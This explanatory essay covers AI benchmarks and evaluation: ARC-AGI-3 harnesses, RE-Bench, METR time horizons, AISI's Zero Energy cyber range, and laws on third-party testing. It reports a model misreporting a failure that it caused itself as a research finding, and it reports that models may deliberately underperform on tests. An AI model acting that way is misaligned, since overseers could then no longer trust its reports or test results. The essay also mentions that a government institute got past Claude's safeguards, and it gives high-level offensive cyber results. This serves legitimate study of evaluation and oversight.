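The adapter affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as if the conditions had been the same. TNW did too, but later pointed out that the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

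The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter's score is more useful as an early warning of what a model can do, because any developer can switch on the same features. Even that score may understate what some models can do. Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

The three models with both scores rank in the same order on each, which recalls Moritz Hardt's argument that rankings stay the same even when scores change. But three models is a very small sample, and GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor are practically tied in the adapter.

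Astra in the adapter needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even once models could finish the games. It called the result a major milestone but was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

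### Losing the thread

Karpathy raised a different objection in November 2024, in response to FrontierMath's release. He wrote that models could solve "complex closed problems" presented neatly in the prompt, but struggled to string together long, independent sequences of steps that a person would find very easy. METR saw something similar on RE-Bench, its test of machine-learning work, where AI agents made early mistakes and then got stuck.

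Pillay returned to the subject in *Why the World's Best AIs Are Bad at Pokémon*, which TIME published on 13 January 2026. Since early 2025, developers had been livestreaming models playing the original Pokémon games. A child can finish one, but it takes many hours of exploring, collecting and fighting, and the player has to keep track of their goals. Pillay argued that these runs reveal more than benchmark numbers. Anyone watching a stream can see how a model goes wrong, such as by losing track of its plan or trying the same dead end again, which a percentage doesn't show.

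A livestream is a poor way to compare models, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, and the Claude models of that year didn't finish Pokémon Red. Joel Zhang, the independent developer behind the Gemini stream, warned against drawing conclusions from this because the two models had different harnesses. His gave Gemini a text map of the places it had explored and helpers for planning routes. Claude had less help with navigation, which is a large part of the game, so the difference in results was partly due to Zhang's software.

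Peter Whidden, who had trained a much smaller AI system to play Pokémon by trial and error, distinguished between knowing what to do and doing it. Large models have been trained on many Pokémon guides and can describe what a player should do next, but they are much worse at carrying it out over thousands of moves without going astray. This distinction explains why a model could do so well on GPQA and so badly at Pokémon. It also means that Pokémon tests almost nothing but execution, since the models start with knowledge of the game.

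By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the first games. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was therefore puzzled by the model's low score on ARC-AGI-3. The two settings, which preserve the model's reasoning and condense its history, were the ones the adapter later used for Astra. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

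Models therefore seemed unable to learn new games partly because they lost their memory between moves. Karpathy's criticism that models lose track of what they are doing was fair in 2024, but whether they do so now depends a good deal on the software around them. His other point, that models do best on closed problems, has held up better.

### Work that someone would pay for

The Center for AI Safety, which helped make Humanity's Last Exam, also uses a test called the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI agents can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.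 The same model scored 63.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. The two tests measure different things, and nobody could have predicted the model's freelance score from its exam score.

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

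The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% also doesn't mean that they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement, much as Karpathy's remark would suggest.

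*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

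No model passed any task, partly because Epoch AI had already dropped one, making a basic chart, that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first try. As with Humanity's Last Exam, removing what models can do lowers their scores. Epoch AI now partly automates making basic charts in its daily work, so the test understates how much of the job models can do.

The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 82% and 65% on Epoch AI's own work. The selection of tasks doesn't explain this gap. The two models were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI had given Fable 5.2 a record 174. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra, but its average on Epoch AI's work was the same 65% that GPT-6 Astra got in October. Unless the tasks or the marking changed between the rounds, none of the gain on the index carried over to that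 work.

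## RE-Bench, safety testing and who should run it

Pillay's sources cared about hard tests partly because of safety. A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can still hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that early tests of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, and that it had stepped up its security and its testing of safeguards as a result.

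Another concern was that a model good at AI research might help build its own successors faster than people could check them. METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to measure how close models were to being that capable. It has seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on specialised hardware, and people and AI agents attempt them under equal time limits.

In METR's paper *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. Much of the agents' early lead came from their ability to write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, who needed part of the two hours to understand the task.

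Hjalmar Wijk of METR told Pillay that agents did best with between 30 minutes and two hours, depending on the agent. After that they tended to get "stuck in a rut", because they struggled to recover from early mistakes. The scoring partly made up for this by letting an agent split its time into several short attempts and counting only the best. An agent could therefore start afresh sixteen times in eight hours, while a person worked continuously on one attempt.

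Wijk was surprised by how well the agents did. He had expected them to solve problems up to a certain size and almost never succeed beyond it, but with enough time and resources they often came close to the median engineer in the study. On the hardware task they beat the best engineer, though METR's researchers cautioned that their participants might not represent the peak of human performance. Pillay added that the results didn't mean AI could automate AI research. Wijk expected RE-Bench would eventually have to be replaced by a harder test, and said that by the time a test saturates, "we need to have harder evals in place".

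### Whether the harder tests were ready

METR designed its next measure to last longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The scale has no upper limit, but to measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. Timing people on such tasks gets slower and more expensive as the tasks get longer. In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's plot of these horizons, "the most famous chart in AI", might soon be obsolete.

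Developers' own tests were also becoming too easy. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted a comment noting that, according to one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), all of its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Wijk had warned of roughly this situation, in which tests can no longer settle the question and weaker evidence takes their place.

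By November, METR was describing the problem in its headlines. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

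One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, so people will still have to write the harder tests for now. The result also suggests that a long time horizon on coding tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a model can run a research programme.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. He compared this with what OpenAI and Google report from real work inside their companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those lengths directly. But a safety tester who relied on the benchmark figure alone could warn of danger much too early.

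METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) approached the question from the other side. Instead of giving models tasks, METR studied whether research at the company was in fact speeding up. Anthropic gave it internal benchmark scores, data on training and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

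A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods, and AI speeds up only improvements in methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and computing power still does, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four.

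Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so tripling that rate with the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, which she raises to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find as research speeds up.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate. With the same equal shares, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times would need about 2.6 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3 times would need 25 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which fits her figure well, but METR had criticised this kind of self-report in May.

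Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He also thinks that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had continued at its old pace apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders could not have detected it with a public benchmark, however hard the questions, because they had no access to those models.

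In cybersecurity, a harder test was ready, but models solved it the first time its makers used it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. It then built several harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to build.

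AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them some extra access at the start. The result therefore measures what the models can do, and members of the public who use them with safeguards on should not get the same help.

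| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Success rates on Zero Energy can't rise any further, but the two models still differ in time and cost. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched it, and published the result about two weeks after the launch. The test could therefore warn OpenAI and the British government in advance, but not the organisations that would have to defend themselves.

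Some cyber tests still contained challenges that AI models could not solve. In September, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" tier. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14% on the easy challenges and 17% on the hard ones, so the labels are an unreliable guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Public benchmarks were less of an obstacle. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his firm's agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks.

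All such results are reliable only if the model performs as well as it can. But Pillay reported in another December 2024 article for TIME that a model may underperform on purpose, which would make a test less useful as a warning.

### Who should test, and who should pay

Hobbhahn told Pillay that compulsory third-party testing was "basically a no-brainer". He argued that developers have perverse incentives when they test their own models, since "the less issues they find, the better", and said that other industries, such as finance, commonly require outside audits. His organisation, Apollo Research, would probably gain from such a rule, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes it. METR's May review supports his argument, because an outside reader found serious gaps in a case that the company had considered good enough to publish.

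OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is some evidence against Hobbhahn's concern. OpenAI disclosed that the model might have reached the company's most serious risk level, and the UK institute's later result supported that rating. But reporting that a model is dangerously capable also publicizes its abilities, so the concern applies more strongly to findings that don't benefit the company in this way, such as a safeguard that fails.

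The strongest argument against compulsory audits is that testers don't yet know how to do them well. Anthropic made a version of it in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The company argued that safety practices were still at an early stage, so a state that prescribed them might misjudge what prevents a catastrophe and burden developers for little benefit. California's governor vetoed the bill that September. Two years later Slater, who was not discussing audits, said something similar about the science: "We are very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. A law passed in the summer of 2026 that named Zero Energy as the official test would have been out of date by December.

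That is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring an outside assessor. A law can let the assessor choose the methods and change them. METR's May review examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusion, so it didn't depend on any benchmark. METR's November assessment combined several kinds of internal evidence, and a saturated test would not have prevented it.

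Access is a harder problem, because even a good tester depends on AI companies' cooperation. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free use of them. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that confidence in this conclusion also rested on OpenAI's answers to a checklist.

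The November assessment went deeper than most, on terms Anthropic had agreed to. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers. METR could still disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but can't check it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A legal duty to let assessors in would give them firmer rights, but companies might then volunteer less than Anthropic did.

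Hobbhahn also objected to how outside testing was funded. Nonprofits and governments made most public evaluations. He put this down to "historical path dependency" and didn't think philanthropists should "effectively subsidize billion dollar companies". He wanted developers to pay for all of it because they create the risk. Besiroglu said running a test could quickly cost $1,000 to $10,000 per model, especially with long or repeated runs. Developers sometimes covered these costs, but Hobbhahn pointed out that building a test costs far more than running it.

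Besiroglu's range has been fairly accurate for Zero Energy. At the median prices, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 and eleven runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. Other tests cost much less or much more. The Decoder reports that one run on the institute's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, whereas Epoch AI's extra attempts at unsolved Erdős problems cost over $220,000 for a single model. These figures exclude the work of building the tests, which took the institute and a security firm five months for Zero Energy.

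If developers pay, they may also gain influence over the tester. OpenAI's ownership of the FrontierMath problems shows how that can happen. In finance, companies pay their own auditors, but regulators set rules on independence and can punish auditors who break them. If AI testing followed Hobbhahn's comparison with finance, the testers would therefore need supervision too. Alternatively, a public body could fund testing through a levy on all developers, so that no developer chooses its own examiner.

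### From promises to laws

When Pillay wrote, no binding rule required third-party testing of leading models. In 2023, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had promised the Biden administration that they would let both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also promised to halt a release or reduce the risk if evaluations found particularly worrying abilities. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on this voluntary basis. The US institute got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

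The main change since then is that some laws now require developers to evaluate their models or explain how they manage the risks. These laws mostly do not require outside testing.

| Arrangement | Status | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Not required, but the European Commission may test a model itself or appoint experts |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Required of companies that sign, with exceptions |
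| California's SB 53 | Binding | Encouraged through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Not required |
| US institute | Voluntary agreements | Encouraged |
| UK institute | Voluntary cooperation | Encouraged |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Encouraged "where appropriate" |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but they may do this internally. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

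California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. Developers must also report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model, though a company can comply by disclosing that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

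Both government institutes have changed their names. The US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with instructions to make voluntary agreements with developers. The British government set up its institute without legal power to demand a model, so the Zero Energy tests needed OpenAI's cooperation. The British institute also expects to test other companies' leading models on the network.

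On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. TNW reported that the signatories promise outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which both made the 2023 promise to the White House, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.
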